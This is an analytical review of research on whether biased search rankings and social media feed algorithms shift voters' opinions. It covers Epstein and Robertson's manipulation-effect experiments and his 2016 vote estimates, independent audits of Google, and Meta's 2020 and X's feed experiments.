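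Of the Indian voters, 58% chose Modi before they searched. Results favouring each candidate brought Gandhi 29 extra votes, Kejriwal 16 and Modi 32. These are increases of 25%, 9% and 7%, so the combined VMP of 10.6% doesn't describe any one candidate's gain. Gandhi's percentage is the highest only because he had the fewest supporters to begin with.

By Epstein and Robertson's formula, biased results would change the winning margin by 8 to 10.6 points if everyone in an electorate were like these 2,150 people. The actual changes in each favoured candidate's margin over his main rival were 6.5 points for Gandhi, 4.8 for Kejriwal and 7.2 for Modi. Zweig illustrates the problem with an invented case in which three candidates each start with 200 supporters in a group of 600 and rise to 420 when the results favour them. VMP is then 110%, because the gain of 220 is divided by the original 200 supporters,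 so it cannot be a share of voters.

Zweig prefers to say that the rankings shifted between 2% and 4% of all voters in the Indian study, depending on the candidate. This figure clearly summarizes the votes before and after, but it has no baseline, and comparing the groups suggests slightly larger effects. The effect on an election also depends on which voters the percentage covers. Zweig believes many of the Indian subjects had already made up their minds, so she treats them as a rough sample of the electorate. Epstein and Robertson say they recruited only undecided voters. If they succeeded, and a tenth of the electorate is undecided, 2% to 4% of undecided voters amounts to only 0.2% to 0.4% of all voters.

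### Warnings and alternating results

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the American experiment with a different election. In the days before the British general election of May 2015, the researchers recruited 3,600 people through Mechanical Turk, mostly Americans, and gave them 30 pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. A third of the subjects saw no warning. Another third saw a banner naming the candidate the rankings favoured. The rest saw the banner and a label beside every result showing which candidate it supported.

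| Warning | VMP | Net movement to the favoured candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 19.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11.0% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5% |

The 39.0% is very close to the 37.1% from 2015, so the result is repeatable with the same method and the same kind of subject. The warnings clearly reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The labels seem to have worked partly by changing what people read. Subjects could see from them that the results began to favour the other candidate at the 16th place, and clicks and reading time jumped there. Some of the improvement may also have come from paid volunteers seeing a banner that announced a bias and guessing what the researchers were studying.

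Epstein and colleagues report that only alternating the results, with one page favouring Cameron and then one favouring Miliband, prevented the effect completely. They conclude that election-related search results might need an equal-time rule. But they also used the alternating order as their control condition, to represent an unbiased ranking. The effect they were measuring is that of a biased ranking, so it is true almost by definition that an unbiased one prevents it.

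Among people who saw no warning, 23% of the alternating group switched candidates after the search, compared with 26% of those who saw biased results. The biased order barely increased switching and mainly changed its direction, with 182 people moving to the favoured candidate and 29 moving away. Since nearly a quarter of the alternating group changed their vote after a few minutes of balanced reading, their first choice was probably close to a guess.

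In both studies, subjects who seemed to notice the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't, unless they had seen a warning. In the British experiment without warnings, VMP was 67.9% among those who noticed and 36.8% among the rest. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people trust search engines so much that they take bias towards a candidate as proof of the candidate's merit. Another possible explanation is that the measure of noticing partly picked out people whom the pages had already persuaded. The phrases that counted as noticing included "nothing positive" and "most of the articles were negative", which someone might write after the pages had convinced them that Miliband was a bad candidate.

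In 2015 Epstein and Robertson wrote that a search company could almost certainly achieve more than they had with their own modest efforts. The 2017 paper is more cautious. It calls its results an upper bound on how much biased rankings influence undecided voters, because the researchers chose the most one-sided pages they could find and most of the subjects were unlikely to hold strong opinions about British politicians.

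### Subjects other than elections

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method on three topics with 1,137 Americans. They collected the data in March 2016, eight years before publication. The questions were whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas) is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They excluded anyone who reported strong beliefs about the topic.

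The number of people choosing the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation. Like VMP, these percentages are relative to the initial number of supporters. The net movement towards the favoured view was 12.6%, 14.7% and 9.5% of the people shown biased results. The researchers did not mask the bias, and between 29% and 50% of those people noticed it.

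So the effect extends beyond candidates. It was smallest on sexual orientation, where people rated their familiarity with both sides' arguments at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 3 or 4 for the other topics. This fits the pattern from the elections, although three topics are too few to establish it.

Three questions are too few to support a claim about "anything at all." Whether people are born gay is a question of fact, and the other two are largely about consequences, so people could change their answers without changing their values. Epstein and Li also didn't test whether the new opinions lasted.

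### Tests by other researchers

Epstein and Li state that other studies have partially or fully replicated the effect many times, and they cite 15 works. Epstein is an author of eight. None of the other seven repeats the voting experiment. One examined how people respond to biased hotel ratings on Booking.com. Another, on vaccination, tested warnings on search results that appeared in random order, so it could not have shown an effect of ranking.

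The list even includes a study that found no effect of order. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) considered two explanations for why biased rankings change opinions. People might give more weight to whatever they read first (an order effect), or they might adopt the view that most of the pages they read support (an exposure effect). Epstein and Robertson's experiments can't separate these, because a biased ranking put one side first and also filled the first screen with pages supporting that side.

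Draws and colleagues showed people a single screen of ten search results, five for each side of a debate. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The 364 participants held only mild opinions on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Some saw the two sides thoroughly mixed, while others saw all five results for one side above all five for the other.

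After reading, 70% of participants changed their answer by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the order of the results made no significant difference to how much they changed it. The researchers calculated that the data were about 8.6 times as probable if order had no effect as if it had one. They conclude that order effects may not cause the search engine manipulation effect, and their exploratory analyses gave some support to exposure as an explanation.

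This is useful evidence, but weaker than it looks, because the main test measured how far people moved and ignored the direction. Suppose everyone who sees the pro-zoo pages first moves one point in favour of zoos, while among people who see a mixed order, half move one point in favour and half move one point against. The average size of the change is one point in both groups, so the test would miss the order's effect on direction. The British election data suggest that this could happen, since biased rankings there changed the direction of people's switches far more than the number of switches. Measuring movement towards the favoured side would have been a better test.

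The balanced list also didn't guarantee that participants read both sides equally. They opened an average of 2.3 pages, mostly from near the top, so those shown the most biased order probably read more from one side. The evidence for exposure has a different weakness, because people chose which pages to open, and someone already coming to favor zoos may prefer pages that defend them.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If people give extra weight to what they read first, a company could sway them even while showing an equal number of pages from each side. If they instead side with the majority of what they read, a balanced first screen would remove most of the effect, and the experiments would mainly show that one-sided reading persuades people who know little about a subject. Draws and colleagues cite independent studies of vaccination and medical treatments in which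 people also moved towards the view favoured by the search results. All of those studies gave one side a majority on the first screen, so they support the general effect but don't show which explanation is right.

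## Did biased search results move real elections?

Epstein and Robertson showed that a one-sided order of results can shift the preferences people state in a simulation. For a search engine to have changed an election, the results that real voters saw must also have favoured one side, and that bias must have changed how some of them voted. Epstein claims both happened in 2016, and says Google's results moved at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton. He has evidence of a small bias in the results that a few dozen people saw, but no evidence about its effect on votes.

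### What 95 people saw

Search results appear on one person's screen and then vanish, so Epstein (2018) argues in *Taming Big Tech* that nobody can study favouritism in them afterwards unless someone stored them at the time. Reading the ranking algorithm wouldn't help much, because complex programs are hard to interpret even for the people who wrote them. Simulated users wouldn't help either, because they lack the long histories that Google uses to personalize results. He based his approach on Nielsen's, which measures television audiences through devices in volunteers' homes.

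His team recruited 95 people in 24 states, who installed an add-on for the Firefox browser. When one of them searched for a term on the team's list, the add-on sent the first page of results to a server, which also saved the ten web pages those results linked to. The team later cut the list from 500 terms to 250, mostly by dropping terms that independent raters considered slanted. From 19 May 2016 until shortly after the election, the team stored 13,207 searches and 98,044 web pages.

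Online workers then rated each page on a scale from −5 (pro-Trump) to +5 (pro-Clinton). The conservative blog RedState (2017) quotes the team's white paper, which reports that Google's results averaged 0.19 and Yahoo's 0.09 across 4,045 searches between 15 October and election day. The search terms averaged −0.08, which is slightly pro-Trump, so Epstein argues that they can't explain the results' pro-Clinton lean.

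A score of 0.19 is about 4% of the way from neutral to the most pro-Clinton rating. The team called the gap between Google and Yahoo highly significant, but the 4,045 searches came from at most 95 people using the same list of terms, so they contain much less independent information than searches by 4,045 separate voters would.

The tilt appeared in all ten positions on the first page, which Epstein presents as a sign of its strength. It also makes the cause harder to identify. The laboratory effect came from putting one side's pages above the other's, whereas here even the tenth result favoured Clinton. If most of the relevant pages on the web favoured her that autumn, any sensible ranking would have produced this pattern. The team saved only the first page of results, so it couldn't compare them with the pages Google ranked lower. TheBlaze, a conservative site sympathetic to the study,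 thought slanted media coverage was a more likely cause than Google's programming.

The people with Gmail accounts are a bigger problem. Epstein had avoided recruiting many of them because Google could identify them, but he kept a few as a comparison group. Their Google results were about one-sixth as biased as everyone else's. He suspects that Google recognized them and sent them neutral results, and the team left them out of its main findings. Another possible explanation is that this small group searched for different things. If the difference was real, it undermines the national estimate, because most of the people who answered his recruitment adverts used Gmail. Unless Google sent neutral results only to people it knew were in the study, millions of ordinary Gmail users would have seen nearly neutral results too.

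### How the tilt became 2.6 million votes

The white paper says Epstein published his prediction of at least 2.6 million votes in February 2016, three months before the team recorded its first search. That same month, a commenter quoted the full range of 2.6 to 10.4 million in *Could Google search results help sway the election?*, a forum thread started by drokhole (2016). The measured tilt of 0.19 therefore can't have determined the estimate, which stayed the same after the team collected its data.

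Epstein has not published the full calculation, but his estimates for different elections have something in common.

| Vote | Votes he says Google could shift | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| British referendum on leaving the EU, 2016 | 239,000 to 956,000 | 4.0 |
| US presidential election, 2016 | 2.6 to 10.4 million | 4.0 |
| US presidential election, 2024 | 6.4 to 25.5 million | 4.0 |

The top of the range is four times the bottom, just as 80% is four times 20%, and those are the two headline figures from the 2015 experiments. About 129 million Americans voted in 2012. If 130 million voted in 2016 and a tenth of them were undecided and online, that makes 13 million people. Twenty percent of them is 2.6 million and 80% is 10.4 million, which matches both ends of the range. This is a guess at his method. If it is right, the upper figure depends on every undecided voter in the country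 shifting as much as the moderate Republicans who showed the largest shift in the laboratory.

The meaning of a "shifted" vote is also unclear. In Epstein and Robertson's formula, this multiplication gives the change in the winning margin, which is twice the number of people who switch sides. The white paper uses it that way when it suggests that Clinton's lead of 2.86 million votes might have been negligible without the bias. But in AIBRT's *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM August 20, 2019* (2019), a page from his institute, Epstein says the bias could convince 2.6 to 10.4 million undecided voters to choose Clinton. If 2.6 million people had switched from Trump to Clinton, the margin would have moved by 5.2 million, and without the bias Trump would have won the popular vote by about 2.3 million.

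Neither version adjusts for the size of the bias. If the top pages in the laboratory averaged 3 on the same scale, and the effect shrinks in proportion to the bias, then a bias of 0.19 would have about a sixteenth of the laboratory effect, and 2.6 million votes would become roughly 165,000. The 3 is hypothetical and the true relationship may not be proportional, but an estimate of Google's influence in 2016 needs some adjustment of this kind. Epstein could reply that voters searched for months and his subjects only for minutes.

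The evidence for the British estimate is even weaker. Epstein (2016), in *The Power of Big Data to Control the Outcome of Elections*, noted that people were searching more for leaving the EU than for remaining. He calculated that search results biased in the same direction could have created a winning margin of 1.6% to 6.6%. The middle of that range is close to the actual margin of 3.8%, but he made the comparison after the vote and had no record of the results people saw. Someone who searches for "leave the EU" may also find articles arguing against it. In the same paper, he repeats his claim that Google was deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections. He reached that figure by comparing winning margins with the shifts from his experiments, which at most identifies elections close enough for a search engine to have decided.

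### Google's denial, the critics and Epstein's replies

In August 2019 Donald Trump tweeted that Google had "manipulated" up to 16 million votes for Clinton. Clinton answered that the study had been debunked and was based on 21 undecided voters. Trump overstated Epstein's upper limit, which was 10.4 million, and Clinton was wrong about the sample, since the searches came from all 95 participants, only 21 of whom had said they were undecided. Still, Epstein's claim is about undecided voters, so having only 21 of them is a real weakness.

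The PolitiFact fact-check *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019) quotes Google's denial: "we have never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment." Google has an interest in saying so, and the denial leaves open whether results can favour a candidate unintentionally. Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School objected that the study let online workers decide what counted as bias, and he ridiculed the explanation for the Gmail results. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms at Northwestern University, said the white paper didn't give enough information to judge its method of estimating votes from searches.

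Reason magazine asked the statistician Aaron Brown to examine the research. According to its article *Does Google Secretly Manipulate Us To Vote for Democrats?*, the experiments have no obvious statistical flaws but don't support the claims about real elections. Brown called it an "absurd assumption" that search results are the only influence on a vote. He said people who change their minds after five minutes of searching will probably change them again, and may be the least likely to vote. He also thought Epstein's numbers were implausible because Facebook's 2010 experiment raised turnout by only about 0.4 points. That comparison is loose, because persuading someone to vote is different from changing whom they vote for.

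Epstein replied that Brown underestimates influences people can't see, especially when they are repeated over months, and that stated intentions are excellent predictors of votes. Intentions stated in polls close to an election often do predict votes, but by then people have had months to form a view. His American subjects had only just read about the candidates, and many switched candidates even after seeing balanced results.

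Brown mentions better evidence that order can affect real votes. Candidates listed first on a ballot get between 1% and 10% more votes than they would if the order were reversed. This evidence is better because the outcome is an actual vote and election officials can vary the order. But unlike someone using a search engine weeks before an election, a voter in a polling booth has no time to look elsewhere for information.

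Epstein's statements about deliberate manipulation conflict. In 2019 he told CNN that he had evidence of bias but none that Google had manipulated anything, according to Salon (2019). In *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes "using subliminal techniques". He also told Reason, "I've never said I know that level of bias was present nationwide," although calculating a national total requires knowing this. He tweeted in 2019 that the bias was absent on Bing and Yahoo, but his 2018 essay reports a smaller pro-Clinton tilt on Yahoo and says the team discarded its Bing data because all of it came from Gmail users.

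### A larger monitoring system

Epstein has since built much larger panels. In 2022 his team stored 2.5 million search results, video recommendations and similar items from 2,742 voters in ten swing states. By December 2023 the panel had more than 13,000 voters in all 50 states. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2024), his May 2024 testimony to a Texas Senate committee, reports a panel of more than 14,500 voters and an archive of over 90 million items.

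Epstein's claims have also grown. *41 Times Google Has Interfered* (2024), a report from the conservative Media Research Center, repeats his estimate that Google's results and voting reminders shifted at least 6 million votes in 2020. In the Texas testimony, Epstein said that Google was sending voter registration reminders to Democrats at two and a half times the rate for Republicans, and that it had flipped hundreds of elections.

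A larger panel answers the complaint that 95 participants were too few, but the archive still can't show how people would have voted if they had seen something else. The claim about reminders is easier to check, because the archive can record whether a reminder appeared on someone's screen. If Google deliberately sent reminders mainly to one party's supporters, it would be doing what Zittrain warned Facebook could do. To check for this, other researchers would need to know whether the Democrats and Republicans on the panel were similar in age and visited the same Google pages equally often.

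Epstein also says that monitoring deters manipulation. He says Google switched off its search bias and partisan voting reminders in November 2020, on the same day that three senators wrote to the company about his findings. But a company would normally remove voting reminders after the general election on 3 November. In 2016, the pro-Clinton tilt also faded within ten days of the election, while his project was still secret. Measured bias could fall because monitoring frightened the company or just because the news changed, and the monitoring data can't show which without a comparison group.

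### Audits by other researchers

Some earlier evidence favours Epstein's view. In December 2015, a University of Maryland team led by Diakopoulos, later one of his critics, checked the first page of Google results for 16 presidential primary candidates. Maryland Today reported an apparent bias in favour of Democrats. The study covered only a few days and only searches for candidates' names.

In one of the most useful later audits, Epstein's co-author Robertson, with Jiang and colleagues, recruited 187 people after Trump's inauguration and collected their search results through a browser extension (*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, 2018). They scored each website by how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared links to it on Twitter. They found little evidence that Google gave people results matching their politics. Results near the bottom of the page leaned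 further left than those near the top, so Google's ordering moved the average to the right.

This study shows that a page of results can lean left overall while its order favours the right. Applying the laboratory findings to Google therefore requires measuring the order separately from the mix of sources. The study doesn't directly contradict the 2016 measurements, since the two covered different months and scored different things.

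In *Search Media and Elections* (2019), Metaxa, Park and colleagues studied the 2018 congressional elections by collecting Google's results for the name of every candidate for federal office, every day for six months. This gave them more than 4 million links. *New Study Finds Search Results Aren't Politically Biased After All*, a blog summary, puts the number of candidates at about 3,000 and says the researchers excluded social media and campaign websites before scoring the news sources. The researchers found no general bias towards either party. Because a program ran the searches, the study couldn't detect favouritism aimed at particular users, which is the kind Epstein worries about most.

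In the *Nature* paper *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) again recorded real people's search results, this time during the 2018 and 2020 elections. Several hundred volunteers took part in each period, and together they supplied about 328,000 pages of results. The researchers compared the links Google showed people with the links they clicked and the other sites they visited. In both periods, people chose more news that matched their own politics, and more unreliable news, than Google had shown them.

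This is strong evidence that users' choices contribute more to partisan reading than Google's selection does. It is weaker evidence on whether Google favours one party. If Google had moved everyone's results slightly to the left, Republicans could still have clicked on more conservative sites than they were shown.

### Why a source's lean doesn't prove favouritism

MRC also cites a 2022 study by AllSides, a company that rates the politics of news outlets, in which 88% of the Google News articles about Trump came from outlets rated as left-leaning. To judge whether that is favouritism, we would need to know what share of all the relevant articles those outlets published. If they published 88%, Google News matched the overall mix. If they published 50%, the selection strongly favoured them, though perhaps because Google prefers larger or more frequently updated sites.

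A source's lean is also a poor guide to the lean of a particular page. Robertson and colleagues used a Twitter-based measure that scores a newspaper as left-leaning if a larger fraction of Democrats than of Republicans share links to it. The newspaper's report on a hurricane gets the same score as its editorial endorsing a Democrat. This weakness affects the reassuring audits too, because a company that wanted to hurt Trump could choose the most damaging articles from centrist newspapers without changing a score based on sources. Epstein's method of rating individual pages is better in this respect, but even an accurate report can hurt a candidate. In October 2016 newspapers published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, and three weeks later they reported that the FBI was examining more of Clinton's emails. A search engine that returned both stories would have helped Clinton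 first and then Trump, without trying to help either.

To show favouritism, researchers would have to compare the pages Google displayed with those it could have displayed, and check whether ordinary criteria such as relevance and freshness explain the difference. Outsiders can approximate this by collecting results far below the first page, but only Google knows all the candidates for each position.

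### The words people type

Users influence their results through the words they search for, before Google ranks anything. In 2019, the sociologist Francesca Tripodi described to the Senate searching YouTube for "PragerU censorship", a phrase used by people who believe YouTube suppresses the conservative group PragerU. The top results were conservative videos supporting that belief.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested whether people's search terms reinforce what they already believe, in 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. Someone who thinks caffeine is healthy may search for its benefits, while a sceptic searches for its dangers. Each gets results that match their search terms and finds little reason to reconsider. The pattern appeared across several topics, on Google and on AI services. When the researchers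 changed a search tool to return broader results for the same narrow question, people changed their beliefs more.

People can therefore get one-sided results even if the search engine favors neither side. This makes Google's influence on committed voters look smaller than Epstein's experiments suggest, because his subjects all read from the same 30 pages whatever they believed. This reasoning applies less to undecided voters, who may type neutral questions. The second half of the finding also supports part of Epstein's case, since a designer who broadens or narrows the results can change what people believe.

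### Simulating more than one search

Epstein's group has kept running simulations, partly to test influences that a single search can't show. In *What would happen if Twitter sent consequential messages...*, Epstein, Tyagi and Wang (2023) ran four experiments in which 2,133 eligible American voters read about the candidates in Australia's 2019 election and then looked through tweets on a mock version of Twitter. The tweets favoured neither side overall, but some people also saw alerts, made to look as if they came from Twitter, saying for example that one candidate had just been charged with a crime. Voting preferences moved by as much as 87%, and only 2.1% of those who got the alerts seemed aware of bias.

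Like VMP, the 87% is a relative increase. The alerts also contained dramatic news about candidates the participants barely knew, so some effect is unsurprising. The experiment mainly adds the idea that a message can be sent only to selected people, which makes it hard to detect. In a real campaign, though, a false report that a candidate for prime minister had been charged with a crime would reach other voters within minutes, and so would the correction.

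*Multiple searches increase the impact of similarly biased search results* reports that people's preferences moved further when they made several biased searches in a row. This gives some support to Epstein's earlier speculation that repetition strengthens the effect. Related simulations exposed people to similar bias on several mock services, which is closer to how voters get information than a single search page. But in both cases every source the subjects saw leaned the same way, while voters who use several real services may find that one contradicts another.

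All these experiments share the main limits of the 2015 design. The services were simulated, the candidates were usually unfamiliar, and people stated their votes minutes after reading. More repetitions within one sitting can't show whether an effect lasts through the following week.

A search company could measure the effect on votes directly by making small, random changes to the order of election-related search results across hundreds of districts, then comparing the official returns. The returns would show how each district voted without identifying individual voters, but the experiment would itself interfere in an election. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

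## Later experiments on whole social media feeds

Social media companies have allowed more direct tests than search companies have. During the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook's owner, Meta, worked with academics to change the feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers for three months. The researchers then asked them about their politics. Facebook's earlier experiments had added one message for a day or reduced the number of posts of one kind for a week, and neither had measured anyone's opinions.

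The 2020 experiments greatly changed what people saw but had almost no measurable effect on their attitudes. A smaller experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found a shift in opinions, but only among people who weren't using a ranked feed when it began.

### Three changes to the Facebook feed

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), where Guess works. The study found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both sites and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023),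 more posts from moderate friends.

The researchers paid most attention to affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. It hardly changed, and *Meta 2020 elections experiments* (2023), a blog post that collects the results, puts the effect below 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about ±0.03.

A second experiment removed posts that friends had reshared from somebody else. The paper is *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*). The effect on polarization was again below 0.03 standard deviations, but people without reshares knew less about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations.

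The third experiment tested the fear that Facebook surrounds people with those who agree with them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from the other side. Among 23,377 volunteers, the researchers moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Those posts then made up 36.2% of the treated group's feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group, or 92 posts on a typical day instead of 143. The treated group saw somewhat more posts from the other side and a larger increase in posts from sources with no clear leaning. They also became more likely to click on or respond to the like-minded posts they still saw.

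Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight measures of attitude, and seven of them moved by 0.03 standard deviations or less. The eighth, which combined vote choice with ratings of the candidates, moved by 0.056, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. The change was also in the opposite direction from what the echo-chamber theory predicts, because people who saw fewer like-minded posts gave answers slightly more in line with their own side.

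One likely reason for these results is that politics is a small part of Facebook. Posts about politics made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and people also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that people have fairly stable attitudes about things that matter to them, so changing one source of information for a few weeks often has no measurable effect. Nyhan and colleagues also suggest that adding like-minded content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them, but for ethical reasons they only tested reducing it.

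All the volunteers had given informed consent, unlike the people in the 2012 emotion experiment. Nyhan and colleagues had also agreed to stop before the election if the treatment affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

### Leaving Facebook altogether

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested the effect of removing the feed entirely. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the service. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to do so for only the first week.

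People who left either service took less part in politics, mainly because they did less of it online. Those who left Facebook seemed to know less general news, though they may also have believed less online misinformation. Polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy barely changed. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump, the result that Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) put in its headline. This result relies on self-reported votes and missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

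The volunteers were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 530 ended up in the main sample. These participants were willing to give up Facebook for $150, so the results may not hold for people who would refuse.

In an earlier deactivation experiment, in 2018, leaving Facebook for a month reduced an index of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. This result is often cited as showing that Facebook polarizes its users. *Meta 2020 elections experiments* points out that the largest component of the index was a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Someone who stops using Facebook will see less news from their own side. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant. The experiment's two measures of affective polarization did not change significantly.

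The evidence on mood is a little stronger. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and combines its results with those of earlier experiments. On average, deactivating Facebook raised people's reported well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. But deactivation removes everything people see and do on Facebook, not just friends' good or bad news.

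### Meta's emergency changes

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Partway through, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, which altered the ranked feed used as the experiment's control condition.

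Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of this difference. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021. The 40.9% figure may therefore overstate how much Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

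By a rough estimate, the objection shrinks the finding but doesn't reverse it. If the measures caused the entire 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have shown about a third more untrustworthy content without them. That would still have been 22% less than the chronological feed showed. But the fall began on 3 November and so covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which puts the difference nearer 32%. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false stories after the election could mean that the measures had a larger effect than the 24% suggests.

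The objection affects the results on attitudes differently. Chance still decided who got which feed, so the comparison between the two groups is valid. But if Facebook's normal ranking polarizes people and the emergency version didn't, moving people off the emergency version would show no benefit. Guess and colleagues had conceded in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science*, which published both the paper and the objection, went further in an editorial. It said the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

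The academics had negotiated real protections. They had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and published results that Meta had no power to block. Guess called the project "a successful model for collaboration", but its independent observer, Michael Wagner, titled his 2023 commentary in *Science* "Independence by permission". The protections couldn't cover Meta's emergency changes to its algorithm, for example. Meta didn't have to register these changes in advance, as researchers can with their plans, and the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm because it knows it is being studied, though they don't claim that Meta did so.

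### What a null result can rule out

"No measurable effect" means no effect large enough for the experiment to detect. By convention, an effect is detectable if it would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. The smallest detectable effect on affective polarization was 0.032 standard deviations in the chronological-feed experiment and 0.019 in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment.

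For votes, the experiments were much less sensitive. Nyhan and colleagues planned theirs to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice, and Guess and colleagues aimed for 1.5. Facebook's 2010 voting message raised turnout by an estimated 0.39 points, about a quarter of that. A feed that changed people's choice of candidate by as much as the message changed turnout would therefore probably have gone unnoticed. The smallest detectable effect falls with the square root of the sample size, so finding a 0.39-point change would take

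(1.6 ÷ 0.39)² ≈ 17

times as many people, or roughly 410,000.

The deactivation study measured turnout from official voting records, but it has the same limit. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has a standard error of up to 0.8 percentage points. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would have to cut that error to 0.2 points for a result of zero to rule out an effect of 0.39 points.

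A related study of political adverts on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which the Cato Institute summarizes as finding "at most, a minimal impact" on political outcomes, did not rule out an effect as large as 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising. Earlier research put the figure for television adverts at 6.

The limits for polarization look tighter, but affective polarization in the United States rose by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or 1.1 over 40 years. The Facebook experiments measured attitudes after about six weeks on average, and could barely have detected an effect as large as a whole year of that increase. *Meta 2020 elections experiments* estimates that social media's total effect on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, since they change one person's feed for a few weeks and leave everyone else's alone. It nevertheless argues that social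 media is probably not the main cause, because polarization began rising long before Facebook existed and didn't rise consistently in other countries.

The null results do rule out some stronger claims. If a few weeks with a different feed moved 3 or 4 of every 100 voters to another candidate, the experiments should have detected it.

### Hostile posts on X

Twitter had run its own feed experiment, keeping a random group of nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that in six of seven countries, algorithmic ranking amplified posts from the mainstream right more than posts from the mainstream left. The study measured which posts reached people but not whether their opinions changed.

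*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets selected by the ranking algorithm left people feeling warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. A reaction to one tweet may fade within minutes, and the study can't show whether such reactions add up to a lasting attitude.

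*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) reports an experiment on general attitudes. For a week, the researchers used a browser extension to place posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms higher in some volunteers' feeds and lower in others'. The change in affective polarization equaled about three years of the national trend.

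At the average rate since 1978, three years' increase is about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, or 0.08 standard deviations. That is small, but more than twice the smallest effect the Facebook experiments could detect, so sample size alone can't explain their null results. The treatments also differed, since Nyhan and colleagues reduced everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, while the X experiment moved only the posts most likely to make people angry at the other party. The X researchers took their last measurements the day after the experiment ended, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts.

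### Turning X's ranking on and off

The Facebook experiments turned off the ranked feed for people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested turning it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between the default ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through a polling company and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks, whichever they had used before. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had started on the ranked feed.

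| Outcome | Turning ranking on (95% interval) | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 points |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points |
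| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 points |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Turning ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people supported.

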